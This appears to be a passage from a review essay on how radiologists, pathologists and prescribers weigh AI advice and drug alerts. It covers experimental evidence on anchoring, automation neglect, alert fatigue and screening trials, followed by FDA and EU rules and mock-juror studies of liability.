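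Radiologists who saw the AI's output alongside the image reported 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% for those who read the image first. This difference was significant only by the team's fairly lenient cut-off of 0.1 (p = 0.07). The radiologists who read first rarely changed their minds after seeing the AI's output. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, equivalent to about 5% of the answers on which they and the AI had disagreed, so they gave the AI close to zero weight.

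It is harder to say whether this was good for the dogs. The AI did better than the radiologists on most measures, so they could have learned from it. But only about half of its flags matched the majority view of the 10 to 13 radiologists who had originally labelled each image, so many of the rejections were justified. Overall accuracy was 91% with the AI alongside, 90% with the AI second and 94% for the AI by itself. These figures mean little because only 7% of the possible findings were present, so answering "no" every time would have scored 93%.

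A better comparison uses the findings on which radiologists usually agree:

| | AI alongside | AI second |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Radiologists who read the images before seeing the AI's output did slightly better when the AI was wrong and slightly worse when it was right. The groups were tiny, but the differences are in the direction one would expect if reading first makes radiologists anchor less on the AI and more on their own opinion.

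Effort, as well as stubbornness, may explain the lack of revisions. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished task takes effort, and the radiologists often spent little time on the AI's output. The answer form was also preset to "no" for all 33 findings. To add a finding, a radiologist had to notice the flag, return to the image and change the answer, and some may have preferred to move on to the next case. If so, the design produced the kind of inertia that leaves default prescriptions unchanged.

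### The effect of a red triangle

The same experiment gives an unusually good estimate of how much a mark influences people beyond the information it carries. A finding with an AI confidence of 59% had no triangle, while one at 60% did, although the evidence was almost identical. Fogliato and colleagues compared findings just below and just above the cut-off:

| AI confidence | Reported with AI alongside | Reported with AI second |
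|---|---|---|
| 55–59%, no triangle | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65%, triangle | 48% | 40% |

The radiologists in the right-hand column answered before seeing the triangle and hardly revised their answers, so it can explain very little of their 15-point rise. The findings just above the cut-off must have looked more convincing even without it. With the AI alongside, the rise was 28 points, so the triangle probably caused about 13 of those points. A regression using the whole range of scores also gives a difference of 13 points.

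Since the radiologists could see the scores, a perfectly rational radiologist would have treated 59% and 60% almost alike. Most of the 13 points therefore count as a nudge, in the sense used in the argument about neutral displays. Reading the images before seeing the AI's output removed nearly all of this nudge. Leaving out the triangle and showing only the score might have done the same, and would also have let radiologists use the AI while they were still deciding.

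The effect of order also depended on how urgent the finding was. Radiologists reported about two thirds of the AI-flagged findings that needed urgent care, in either order. They reported 76% of the less urgent ones when the AI's output was shown alongside and 65% when it was shown second. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the results, but it suggests that radiologists look more carefully for themselves when an error could kill the animal.

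### First opinions in pathology

An experiment in pathology measured how far experts moved their estimates towards an AI's and how often this caused errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Laboratories use this percentage to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for genetic testing. The experts made their estimates alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. A ten-second countdown put them under time pressure for half of the images.

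The AI improved the estimates on average. Without time pressure, the mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. The researchers counted harmful changes using the 25% tumour-cell threshold for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (about 7%), the expert had been on the correct side of 25% but followed the AI to the wrong side. In another 29, the AI led the expert from the wrong side to the correct one.

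A regression shows how these reversals can happen without experts simply copying the AI. It gave the expert's earlier estimate a weight of 0.55 in the final estimate, and the AI's a weight of 0.44. An expert who had said 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would end up at roughly 29%. That compromise crosses the threshold, so the laboratory might test a sample that contains too little tumour DNA and miss a mutation that would have changed the patient's treatment.

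The 7% figure understates the risk when the AI is wrong because, like the 5.2% among Goddard's general practitioners, it is a share of all cases. Rosbach and colleagues don't report how many cases gave an expert the chance to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one.

The paper concludes that the experts seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first opinion, whether or not the AI was right. Its evidence is that experts crossed the threshold to agree with the AI only 67 times. This evidence would be stronger if the paper also reported how often the expert and the AI had been on opposite sides of the threshold. The first opinions were also at least two weeks old, so an expert who gave a similar answer again may have been seeing the same thing in the image rather than defending an answer she remembered.

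A further analysis suggests that the experts were more discerning than this conclusion implies. They gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. However, experts who had made a poor first estimate would probably have improved somewhat on a second attempt without any AI, and this would look like moving towards good advice. A group that read the images twice unaided would have shown how much of the difference came from better judgement about the AI, and how many of the 38 harmful reversals were ordinary inconsistency.

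Time pressure did not make harmful reversals more common; there were 19 in each half of the experiment. But it raised the weight pathologists gave the AI from 0.41 to 0.48, and the estimates in those reversals were off by an average of 28 percentage points instead of 19. A hospital that adopts AI so that pathologists can work faster may therefore make them depend on it more.

### When late advice changes a decision

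Clinicians sometimes abandon their first reading. In the Milan mammography experiment, reading the images first gave radiologists almost no protection against the altered BI-RADS categories. One likely reason is that the planted errors were plausible, as AuntMinnieEurope describes them, since each was only one category away from the model's own answer. Moving from "benign" to "probably benign" is easier than admitting to an overlooked tumour. The Milan radiologists also had far fewer answers to reconsider than the veterinary radiologists.

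Advice shown after a radiologist's first reading can also improve detection. Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, reviewed experiments on finding lung nodules in CT scans. When software acted as a second reader, after the radiologist's own reading, average sensitivity ranged from 21% to 73% without it and from 38% to 86% with it. When radiologists used the software during their reading, the ranges were 64% to 72% without it and 80% to 84% with it. The second-reader results show that radiologists will accept a late prompt, perhaps because a mark on a missed nodule is quick to check. The figures can't show which order is better, because the studies used different scans and software, some of it quite old.

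The German screening programme's safety net is probably the best example of late advice in ordinary practice. Radiologists accepted nearly half of its alerts, compared with a 5% revision rate in the veterinary experiment. Radiologists using the safety net don't have to review dozens of answers, most of which already match the AI's. But it sends alerts only about examinations they have cleared, so it can't stop them from recalling a healthy woman.

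Radiologists can also consider the AI's opinion in a consensus discussion after independent readings, as in ScreenTrustCAD. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues found that among women recalled after the discussion, cancer was more common when the AI had flagged the mammogram than when a radiologist had. The AI's flags may have been more accurate. But the panel may also have been more sceptical of the AI and recalled only the women whose images looked most worrying. In that case, the panel could have dismissed some cancers that it would have investigated if a radiologist had flagged them.

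### The cost in time

Reading the scan before seeing the AI's output appears to take longer, though how much longer is very uncertain. Singh and colleagues estimate that using AI as a second reader added 78 seconds per CT scan, while using it concurrently saved 11 seconds. Neither result was statistically significant. The plausible range for a second reader ran from 58 seconds saved to 213 seconds added, and the range for concurrent reading extended about eight minutes in either direction. If the 78-second estimate were correct, a radiologist who read 40 scans in a day would need an extra 52 minutes.

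The time saving was clearer in the aneurysm experiment, where readers had the AI's marks from the start. According to *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, mean reading time fell from 179 seconds to 136. Inexperienced readers saved the most time, 64 seconds per scan, and found every aneurysm with the AI's help, compared with 69% without it. They also accepted its false alarms most often. Requiring them to read each scan before seeing the AI's marks might reduce those mistakes, but it would probably lose much of the time saved.

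In the veterinary experiment, both groups spent an average of about 190 seconds per image, so recording a first opinion took no measurable extra time. But radiologists who saw the AI's output only after recording an opinion rated its contribution to their speed at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.2 among those who saw it alongside the image. They also found it useful for fewer images (17% compared with 36%), although that difference could be due to chance. Staff who find a step slow and unhelpful may well start to skip it, for example by entering a token first answer to reveal the AI's output. The hospital's records would then show an independent opinion that nobody had formed, which could mislead jurors as well as researchers.

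Radiologists can learn the AI's opinion before they open the images. In the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, the worklist showed which examinations the AI had tagged "normal". Some radiologists read all of these in the AI-supported viewer, then switched to other software for the rest, partly because consensus conferences ran more smoothly when everyone had used the same viewer. These radiologists therefore knew that the AI considered the whole batch normal before they looked at the first examination. The switching also meant that examinations read with and without AI were no longer comparable, so the researchers had to change their analysis.

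## What is lost when clinicians ignore good advice?

Clinicians often give correct advice too little weight, but how much patients lose depends on the kind of advice. In a large experiment, radiologists who saw predictions from an AI more accurate than most of them did not become more accurate on average. Prescribers dismiss about four in five drug-interaction alerts, many of them rightly. In breast screening, by contrast, radiologists who use AI have found more cancers than those who don't.

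### Predictions that radiologists underused

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, to assess chest X-rays from 324 Stanford patients. The AI, an academic model called CheXpert, gave a percentage chance for each abnormality. Many chest abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five chest specialists as the correct answer. Before starting, participants read about the AI's past performance and studied its output for 50 example patients. In a closing survey, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate.

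The AI had an AUC of 0.85, higher than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy stayed the same. Access to the patient's clinical history, which the AI lacked, cut their average error by 4%.

The average was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists improved when the AI predicted with high confidence that an abnormality was absent, and when they had been unsure themselves. They got worse when the AI's prediction fell in the middle of the scale, and when they had already been confident that nothing was wrong.

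To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues modeled how radiologists update their beliefs and estimated the weights they gave to the AI's evidence and their own. A perfect Bayesian would give each a weight of 1. The radiologists gave 0.26 to the AI's evidence and 0.88 to their own, which is strong automation neglect. With these weights, a radiologist who should raise her estimate from 20% to 69% after a flag would raise it only to about 34%. Kovach and colleagues also found automation neglect when members of the public judged people's ages, so it isn't unique to radiologists.

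Fear of liability seems to explain the results less well than the researchers' model does, though it may be simpler. A radiologist who worries about lawsuits may accept the AI's advice only when it makes her more suspicious, but these radiologists also lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent. The model also fitted the data better than a rule of always reporting the higher of the two estimates.

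### Counting the same evidence twice

Underweighting can't explain why some predictions made radiologists worse, because adjusting too little in the right direction is still an improvement. In the best-fitting version of the model, radiologists also mistakenly treat the AI's prediction as independent of what they have already seen.

Suppose 10% of patients have a certain abnormality and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance of it. On its own, that prediction multiplies the odds by almost four. A radiologist who has seen a worrying shadow and put the chance at 50% would raise her estimate to about 59% using the weights above. But the AI has analysed the same X-ray, and it may usually give well over 30% when an image looks this suspicious to a radiologist. In that case its 30% is mildly reassuring, and she should lower her estimate.

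Agarwal and colleagues sorted the radiologists' assessments by how someone who ignored the overlap would respond to the AI. The average error, measured as the gap between the radiologist's estimate and the correct answer, was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of assessments | Actual change in error with AI | Change if radiologists had combined the evidence correctly |
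|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, but not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Moves the right way, possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The actual change in error, with each row weighted by its share, was almost exactly zero. Using the AI correctly would have reduced the error by about 0.077, or roughly a third. That is a large loss, although some of it may come from badly scaled probabilities rather than wrong diagnoses. The best combination of radiologist and AI had an AUC of 0.88, only slightly above the AI's own 0.85.

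The paper also simulates a radiologist who allows for the overlap but gives the AI only about half the weight it deserves. Under the same weighting, her error would fall by an estimated 0.054, or 70% of the possible gain. So the radiologists seem to have lost more by ignoring the overlap than by being too cautious. Telling them to trust the AI more could backfire, because they would move further in the wrong direction on the cases in the bottom row.

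About 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI than without it. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. Agarwal and colleagues cite later work by Daniel Martin in which radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy benefited more from the AI.

### Giving each case to the radiologist or the AI

Because radiologists combined the AI's predictions with their own judgment so poorly, Agarwal and colleagues propose that hospitals usually assign each case to either the AI or a radiologist. The AI would decide the cases where it was confident, and radiologists would read most of the others without seeing its prediction.

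The best way to divide cases between radiologists and the AI depends on how a hospital values a missed diagnosis against a radiologist's time, which the researchers priced at $10 per patient. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As that cost rises, radiologists take part in up to 51% of cases, and in most of those they work without the AI. The most accurate division produces fewer errors than having radiologists read every case alone, and it saves $4.90 of radiologist time per patient. If radiologists were perfect Bayesians, the AI would assist them in many more cases.

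Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the paper, made a similar argument with the cardiologist Eric Topol in a July 2025 editorial. According to RSNA, they called for a clear separation of roles, and Rajpurkar described the field as "stuck between distrust and dependence".

The proposal has a practical weakness because it handles one abnormality at a time. If the AI makes a confident prediction that a patient's lungs are clear but an uncertain one about the heart, a radiologist still has to open the image, which loses much of the time saving. Radiologists may also read differently if they know they receive only the cases the AI could not classify confidently. Agarwal and colleagues leave that question to future work, but the selective-prediction experiment gives some reason for concern, because clinicians who knew the system had withheld a score treated patients differently from clinicians working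 alone.

Radiologists might also learn to use the AI better over months. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as one hospital system introduced AI for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged, and by the second year they rejected 12%.

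The fall in overrides may mean that the radiologists learned the AI was usually right, or that they stopped checking. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings while others accepted nearly all, and if they were reading similar scans, at least one group was making many mistakes. Patient mortality did not change, even though each radiologist's monthly volume nearly doubled. This is reassuring about the faster pace, but mortality is too blunt a measure to show whether radiologists rejected the right findings.

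### Alert fatigue

Prescribers reject far more advice than these radiologists did. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) pooled studies of drug-interaction alerts and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of the alerts. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. Their preprint, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, had not been peer reviewed.

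The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which clinicians see so many irrelevant warnings that they stop considering each one. An article from Pharmaceutical Press describes an emergency department where only 28 of 382 alerts over ten months were clinically appropriate. A doctor who closed all of them unread would have been right 93% of the time. She would also have saved time on every patient and rarely seen any harm from the other 7%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes the result as a kind of automatism, in which clinicians override alerts by habit and overlook those that could have prevented harm.

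*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* counted 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Inpatient orders triggered 323 alerts per 100 medicines, so a doctor who ordered eight medicines for a newly admitted patient could expect about 26 warnings. Clinicians overrode 95% of all alerts and gave no reason for more than a third.

Experiments on alerts are a limited guide to how well alerts work in hospitals. Correct alerts sharply reduced dangerous prescribing among the students in Lyell's study, but those students saw only a few alerts, and about half were correct. The same alert would probably prevent fewer errors if it came after 25 irrelevant ones.

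### Justified and harmful overrides

Some overrides are justifiable, so a high override rate doesn't show that clinicians are ignoring good advice. HealthExec's trade-press report *JAMIA* describes a framework from Allison McCoy's team at Vanderbilt University that separates justifiable overrides from cases where a clinician failed to follow a sound alert. Someone must review the patient's record to make this distinction, which is slow, so researchers usually check only a small sample.

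*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied drug interaction alerts in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The practices had already removed many unimportant alerts, and clinicians accepted 40% of the 24,849 that remained. Reviewers judged 68% of 496 overrides appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks including sharp falls in blood pressure, heart damage and serotonin syndrome, a toxic reaction to certain drug combinations.

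If the same proportions held for every override in the study, clinicians wrongly dismissed about 4,700 alerts in three years. If every accepted alert was sound, they heeded about two thirds of the sound alerts. Both figures are rough because the sample came only from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. These clinicians may have been careless, or may have treated complicated patients for whom standard warnings were often wrong.

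Other studies have found very different rates. O'Sullivan and colleagues report that the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. The type of alert matters a good deal. In the Saudi hospitals, reviewers most often faulted overrides of drug-allergy warnings, where a mistake can cause anything from hives to anaphylactic shock. The reasons clinicians enter don't help much in judging an override, since a common one, "Will monitor", could mean that the clinician had a careful plan or just wanted to close the window quickly.

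The override rate is also a poor target for improvement. Suppose a doctor receives 100 alerts, of which 20 are relevant. She heeds 14 of those 20 and overrides the other 86 alerts, so her override rate is 86%. If the hospital removes 60 of the irrelevant alerts and she behaves exactly as before, the rate falls to 65% without protecting any more patients. The hospital should instead measure the share of relevant alerts that she heeds, which is 70% in both cases. If that share rises after the irrelevant alerts are removed, alert fatigue was probably part of the problem.

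Hospitals commonly try to reduce alert fatigue by showing only severe drug interactions, or by checking the patient's laboratory results before showing a warning. Each filter will occasionally hide an alert that mattered. Whether patients benefit overall is largely unknown, because only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed measured clinical outcomes.

### What happened with older software

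Computer-aided detection, the earlier generation of mammography software, shows that correct prompts don't necessarily help patients. In the 2007 study by Fenton and colleagues, a random healthy woman looked more suspicious than a random woman with cancer about 8% of the time without the software and 13% with it. Lehman and colleagues likewise found no improvement in accuracy in a large 2015 study.

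Neither study was randomised, so differences between clinics or patients may have affected the results. But one plausible explanation, as with drug alerts, is that when nearly every mark is harmless, radiologists who dismiss marks by habit also dismiss some that show cancer, while those who take every mark seriously recall more healthy women.

### What happens in screening with current AI

Results with newer AI are much better. The table compares the number of cancers found per 1,000 examinations or women screened. (The MASAI rates are calculated from its published sensitivity and interval cancers.)

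| Study | Comparison | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | Randomised | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| PRAIM, Germany | Radiologists chose when to use AI | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| General radiologists using DeepHealth's system | Adjusted, not described as randomised | 3.76 | 4.99 |

MASAI gives the strongest evidence because it randomised women and followed them for two years, long enough to count interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next examination is due. Gommers and colleagues report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio is 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI may have reduced these cancers by about a third or increased them by almost a fifth. The trial was designed to show only that AI was no more than 20% worse, and the results met that standard.

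Lund University, which led the trial, reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Together with the published sensitivities of 80.5% and 73.8%, these counts imply that screening detected about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76. But there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI, so without it most of the additional cancers would probably have been diagnosed after the two years, or never.

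Detecting cancers that would never have caused trouble is a concern because women then receive treatment they didn't need. Conti, Capetti and colleagues report in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* that MASAI's early results included 60 in-situ cancers (which have not spread into surrounding tissue) with AI and 38 without. The final results are somewhat more reassuring, because sensitivity with AI was higher for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 compared with 89) or larger than about two centimetres (38 compared with 48), though the researchers did not test whether these last two differences could be due to chance.

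In MASAI, radiologists also seem to have taken much of the AI's correct advice. Most examinations in the AI group had one reader instead of two, which reduced the reading workload by 44%. The extra cancers found in that group therefore can't be explained by extra reading, and are probably due to the AI's scores and marks. Conti and colleagues note that the radiologists looked at each examination first without the marks and then with them, so advice was evidently still useful after a first look.

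Radiologists may have done better here than in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues because the advice took a different form. A mark on a mammogram shows a radiologist where to look, and she can judge the spot herself. If she is told only that there is a 30% chance of an abnormality somewhere on a chest X-ray, she has no particular spot to check and must decide how much to trust the number. No experiment described here has compared the two forms of advice on the same images.

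PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, was larger but provides weaker evidence. Among 463,094 women, radiologists using AI found 17.6% more cancers and recalled slightly fewer women. About 18% of the women they recalled had cancer, compared with 15% of those recalled without AI. The figures are encouraging, but radiologists chose which examinations to read with AI, and the adjustment for this may be incomplete. Detection rates also can't show how many of the extra cancers would have become dangerous.

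The third study in the table, published in *Radiology* in July 2026, concerned doctors who don't specialise in breast imaging. Hall (2026), in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*, describes it as a prospective study with 60 general radiologists and 35 breast specialists. The general radiologists had a median of 19 years' experience, compared with 11 for the specialists, but they presumably read fewer mammograms.

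*Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients* (Axente, 2026) reports that general radiologists' detection rate rose by a third with AI, to a level comparable with that of specialists using the same system. It is an announcement by the communications director of DeepHealth, which sells the software, and it claims only that the system "is associated with" better detection. The system is also a workflow with several stages, so the AI's marks may not account for the whole improvement. If the result holds up, patients whose mammograms go to general radiologists could lose the most when those radiologists ignore the AI.

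The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* reports that MASAI was limited to one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and that most of the radiologists were experienced. A much larger trial, EDITH, may show whether AI helps in England's screening programme. It began recruiting in late 2026, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million.

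### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation shows how much correct prompts have to help to make up for the cancers that readers miss when the AI is silent. It is an illustration, not an estimate for any real programme. Suppose the AI marks 90% of cancers, and that readers lose 32 percentage points of sensitivity on the rest, as they did in Nottingham. Out of 1,000 cancers, the AI leaves 100 unmarked, and readers miss 32 that they would have found alone. To break even, they must find 32 more of the 900 marked cancers, which is a gain of about 3.6 points. In general:

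required gain = loss on unmarked cancers × (share unmarked / share marked)

| Share of cancers the AI marks | Gain needed on marked cancers |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1.7 points |
| 90% | 3.6 points |
| 80% | 8.0 points |
| 65% (the Nottingham test set) | 17.2 points |
| 54% | 27.3 points |

The last row may be impossible to achieve. Sensitivity in MASAI's comparison group was 74%. If readers would find that share of the marked cancers by themselves, even perfect use of the marks could add only 26 percentage points. An AI that marks 90% of cancers could easily break even, as long as radiologists don't dismiss its correct marks. If they accepted only half of the marks on cancers they had overlooked, they would still gain 13 points.

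The 90% assumption is reasonable for some software and follow-up periods. At Johns Hopkins, the AI placed 92% of cancers above its lower cut-off. But *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 British mammograms and found a sensitivity of 54%, compared with 44% for the first human reader. That study counted cancers diagnosed up to 39 months after screening, many of which may have been invisible or absent on the original images.

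The Nottingham figure may overstate the loss in practice. Its readers found 71% of the AI's missed cancers when working alone, so they had many correct detections to lose. In a clinic, radiologists may often miss the same cancers that the software misses. If they would find only 40% of those cancers unaided, and lost the same proportion of these detections as in Nottingham, the loss would be 18 points and the required gain would be 2 points. A second radiologist, where a programme has one, might also find some of the missed cancers.

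Test-set figures could understate the loss in clinics, where cancer is much rarer and radiologists who have used an AI for years may trust it more when it flags nothing. Radiologists there also have a queue of women waiting and no reason to look for errors planted by researchers.

MASAI provides a rough check on this calculation. Its net gain in sensitivity was 6.7 points, which already accounts for any cancers that radiologists missed because the AI did not flag them. If those misses had lowered sensitivity by the full 3.2 points in the example, the AI's correct advice would have had to raise it by about 10 points. Radiologists could also achieve such a gain by recalling many more healthy women, a harm that the calculation ignores, but specificity in MASAI was the same in both groups.

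## What do regulators and courts expect of the tool and the clinician?

US regulators exempt much medication software from medical device rules if clinicians can check the basis of its advice, but they regulate radiology AI as a device no matter how plainly it presents its output. They don't require decision support to be neutral. Courts judge the clinician more than the tool's display. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that a radiologist who overrules a correct AI is more likely to lose a lawsuit than one who misses the same finding without AI.

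### Which software counts as a medical device

In December 2016, Congress excluded some decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates devices in the United States, explains how it applies the exclusion in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version dates from 29 January 2026. It isn't legally binding, but it shows which products the agency plans to pursue. Software escapes the device rules only if its intended purpose meets all four of these criteria:

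1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

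Software that marks a mammogram fails the first criterion. A version that listed its scores in plain type would also fail, so tool-side zero weight doesn't help a manufacturer meet this criterion. Software that works from the radiologist's written report can meet it, because FDA treats a statement such as "a BIRADS category 4 lesion is present" as medical information. Most of the medication software in the experiments above would meet the first three criteria. The table shows how FDA treats several kinds of software.

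| Software | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights abnormalities on a scan | Device | Analyses an image |
| Lists follow-up options after a mammogram report, without adequately disclosing its inputs | Device | The clinician can't review the basis |
| Raises an alarm for sepsis | Device | Gives a specific output for an urgent decision |
| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms and history | Device, but FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules | Gives a single recommendation |
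| Ranks treatment options for arthritis | Exempt if the clinician can review the basis | Offers options |
| Warns of drug interactions | Exempt if the clinician can review the basis | Matches medical information to reference sources |

The status of most drug alerts therefore depends on the fourth criterion. FDA suggests that interaction alerts link directly to a trusted, current source. The alerts in Lyell's experiment had such a link, but students still followed most of the false warnings. Quoting the source in the alert, as Liu's system did, may help more.

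### What changed in 2026

FDA's previous version of the guidance, from September 2022, was stricter about the third criterion. Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022) is a transcript of that version, despite its title. Under that version, software failed the criterion if it gave a specific output or directive, or supported an urgent decision. FDA counted a risk score for a particular disease as a specific output. It also warned that clinicians might be more prone to automation bias when they saw one answer instead of a list.

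The 2026 version keeps the rule against specific outputs, but FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. FDA's examples include the antibiotic tool in the table and software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of cardiovascular events.

Law firms disagree about whether software that gives a single recommendation is a medical device. In National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the firm Polsinelli says that it is still a device, but that FDA will not enforce device requirements for it. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* says that such software can now be "non-device".

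Polsinelli's reading fits the text. FDA states that a specific output "fails Criterion 3" and then offers enforcement discretion, which would be unnecessary if the software were not a device. Two FDA officials confirmed this reading in a March 2026 webinar. Their slides, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), describe the antibiotic tool and similar examples as meeting every criterion except the third. A company that relies on this policy is still selling a device, and FDA could resume enforcement without a change in the law.

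The policy also requires that only one option be clinically appropriate, and Polsinelli points out that FDA doesn't explain how it will judge this. Even FDA's own example seems to stretch the phrase, since several antibiotics would suit many infections. And because a wrong drug can't be the only appropriate option, the condition can be met only when the software's recommendation is right, whereas automation bias does harm when the recommendation is wrong.

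FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias and time pressure from the third criterion to the fourth. The version of 6 January 2026 still mentioned urgent decisions under the third, which Polsinelli suspected was an oversight, and the 29 January correction removed it. The move makes little difference to software for urgent decisions, because failing one criterion is enough to make software a device. FDA still intends to oversee a tool that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours as a device.

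Cooley objects that FDA still supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 paper published by an aeronautics institute. That is a fair criticism of the citation, but there is now much better evidence that clinicians follow wrong advice. There is less evidence for FDA's more specific claim that urgency increases the bias. In Rosbach's experiment, pathologists under time pressure gave the AI somewhat more weight but did not change correct judgments to wrong ones more often. FDA's simpler argument, that a doctor with no time can't review the basis of a recommendation, holds whether or not urgency increases the bias.

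The 2026 version no longer contains the warning about single answers. The experiment by Spitzer and colleagues does not support that warning, though the warning was plausible. Radiologists in the experiment agreed more often with wrong ranked lists than with wrong single diagnoses.

### Does "influence" permit nudging?

FDA allows exempt software to "enhance, inform and/or influence" a decision if it is not intended to replace or direct the clinician's judgement. According to Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022), FDA distinguished software that "informs" clinical management from software that "drives" it in a 2019 draft. The word "influence" includes much of what falls between informing and driving.

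Most nudges seem to fit within it. FDA expressly accepts prioritised lists, which depart from tool-side zero weight. A nudge in Thaler and Sunstein's sense is easy to avoid, so it influences a doctor without directing her. A hard stop like the one in Philadelphia looks much more like a directive. Defaults are harder to classify, and FDA doesn't discuss them. An order set with one anticoagulant already ticked offers several options, but it also selects a specific treatment.

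The fourth criterion discourages hidden influence over what the software recommends. In FDA's example of a ranked list of cancer drugs, the software shows the basis of the ranking and identifies the studies that best match the patient. FDA also wants recommendations to be based on inputs that don't omit material information, a standard that Practice Fusion's pain alert probably would not have met. But a developer can fully explain a recommendation without explaining its presentation, and the criterion doesn't specifically require a reason for a mark such as the red triangle in Fogliato's experiment.

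The criterion also concerns the developer's intent, and FDA says only that developers may "in some cases" need to test usability. So a product could meet the criterion even if clinicians accepted nearly everything the product recommended.

### Disclosure in US records and oversight in Europe

The US health department certifies electronic record systems under a separate programme. From January 2025, the department's HTI-1 rule required developers of certified systems to give users plain-language information about the decision support they supplied. For predictive models, this included the intended use, the training data, tests of validity and fairness, and who funded development. In December 2025 the department proposed removing these "model card" requirements, so a hospital should confirm their current status before relying on them.

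The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, explicitly mentions automation bias. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, interpret that output correctly, and disregard or override it. The Act also requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training.

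These duties don't yet apply to radiology AI, because the EU has postponed them. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by EU product-safety laws, which include the rules on medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists separately, such as hiring.

Awareness is probably the least useful part of Article 14. Lyell's students knew the alerts were sometimes wrong, and the physicians in Pakistan had taken a 20-hour course on AI, but wrong advice still misled both groups. The ability to override the output matters more, provided clinicians have the time and information to use it.

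### Blame for overruling a correct AI

Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how the public judges a radiologist who disagrees with AI. More than 1,300 US adults acted as jurors in two invented malpractice cases, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the bleeding, and whether jurors learned the AI's error rates.

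| What jurors learned about the AI | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleeding, and jurors learned its false omission rate | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleeding | Nearly 75% |

The false omission rate is the share of an AI's negative results that are wrong. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic, and that error rates make them more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it. That can't explain the fall from 50% to 33%, because the radiologist and the AI agreed in those cases. If the false omission rate was low, jurors may have concluded that any bleeding that such a reliable system missed must have been hard to see.

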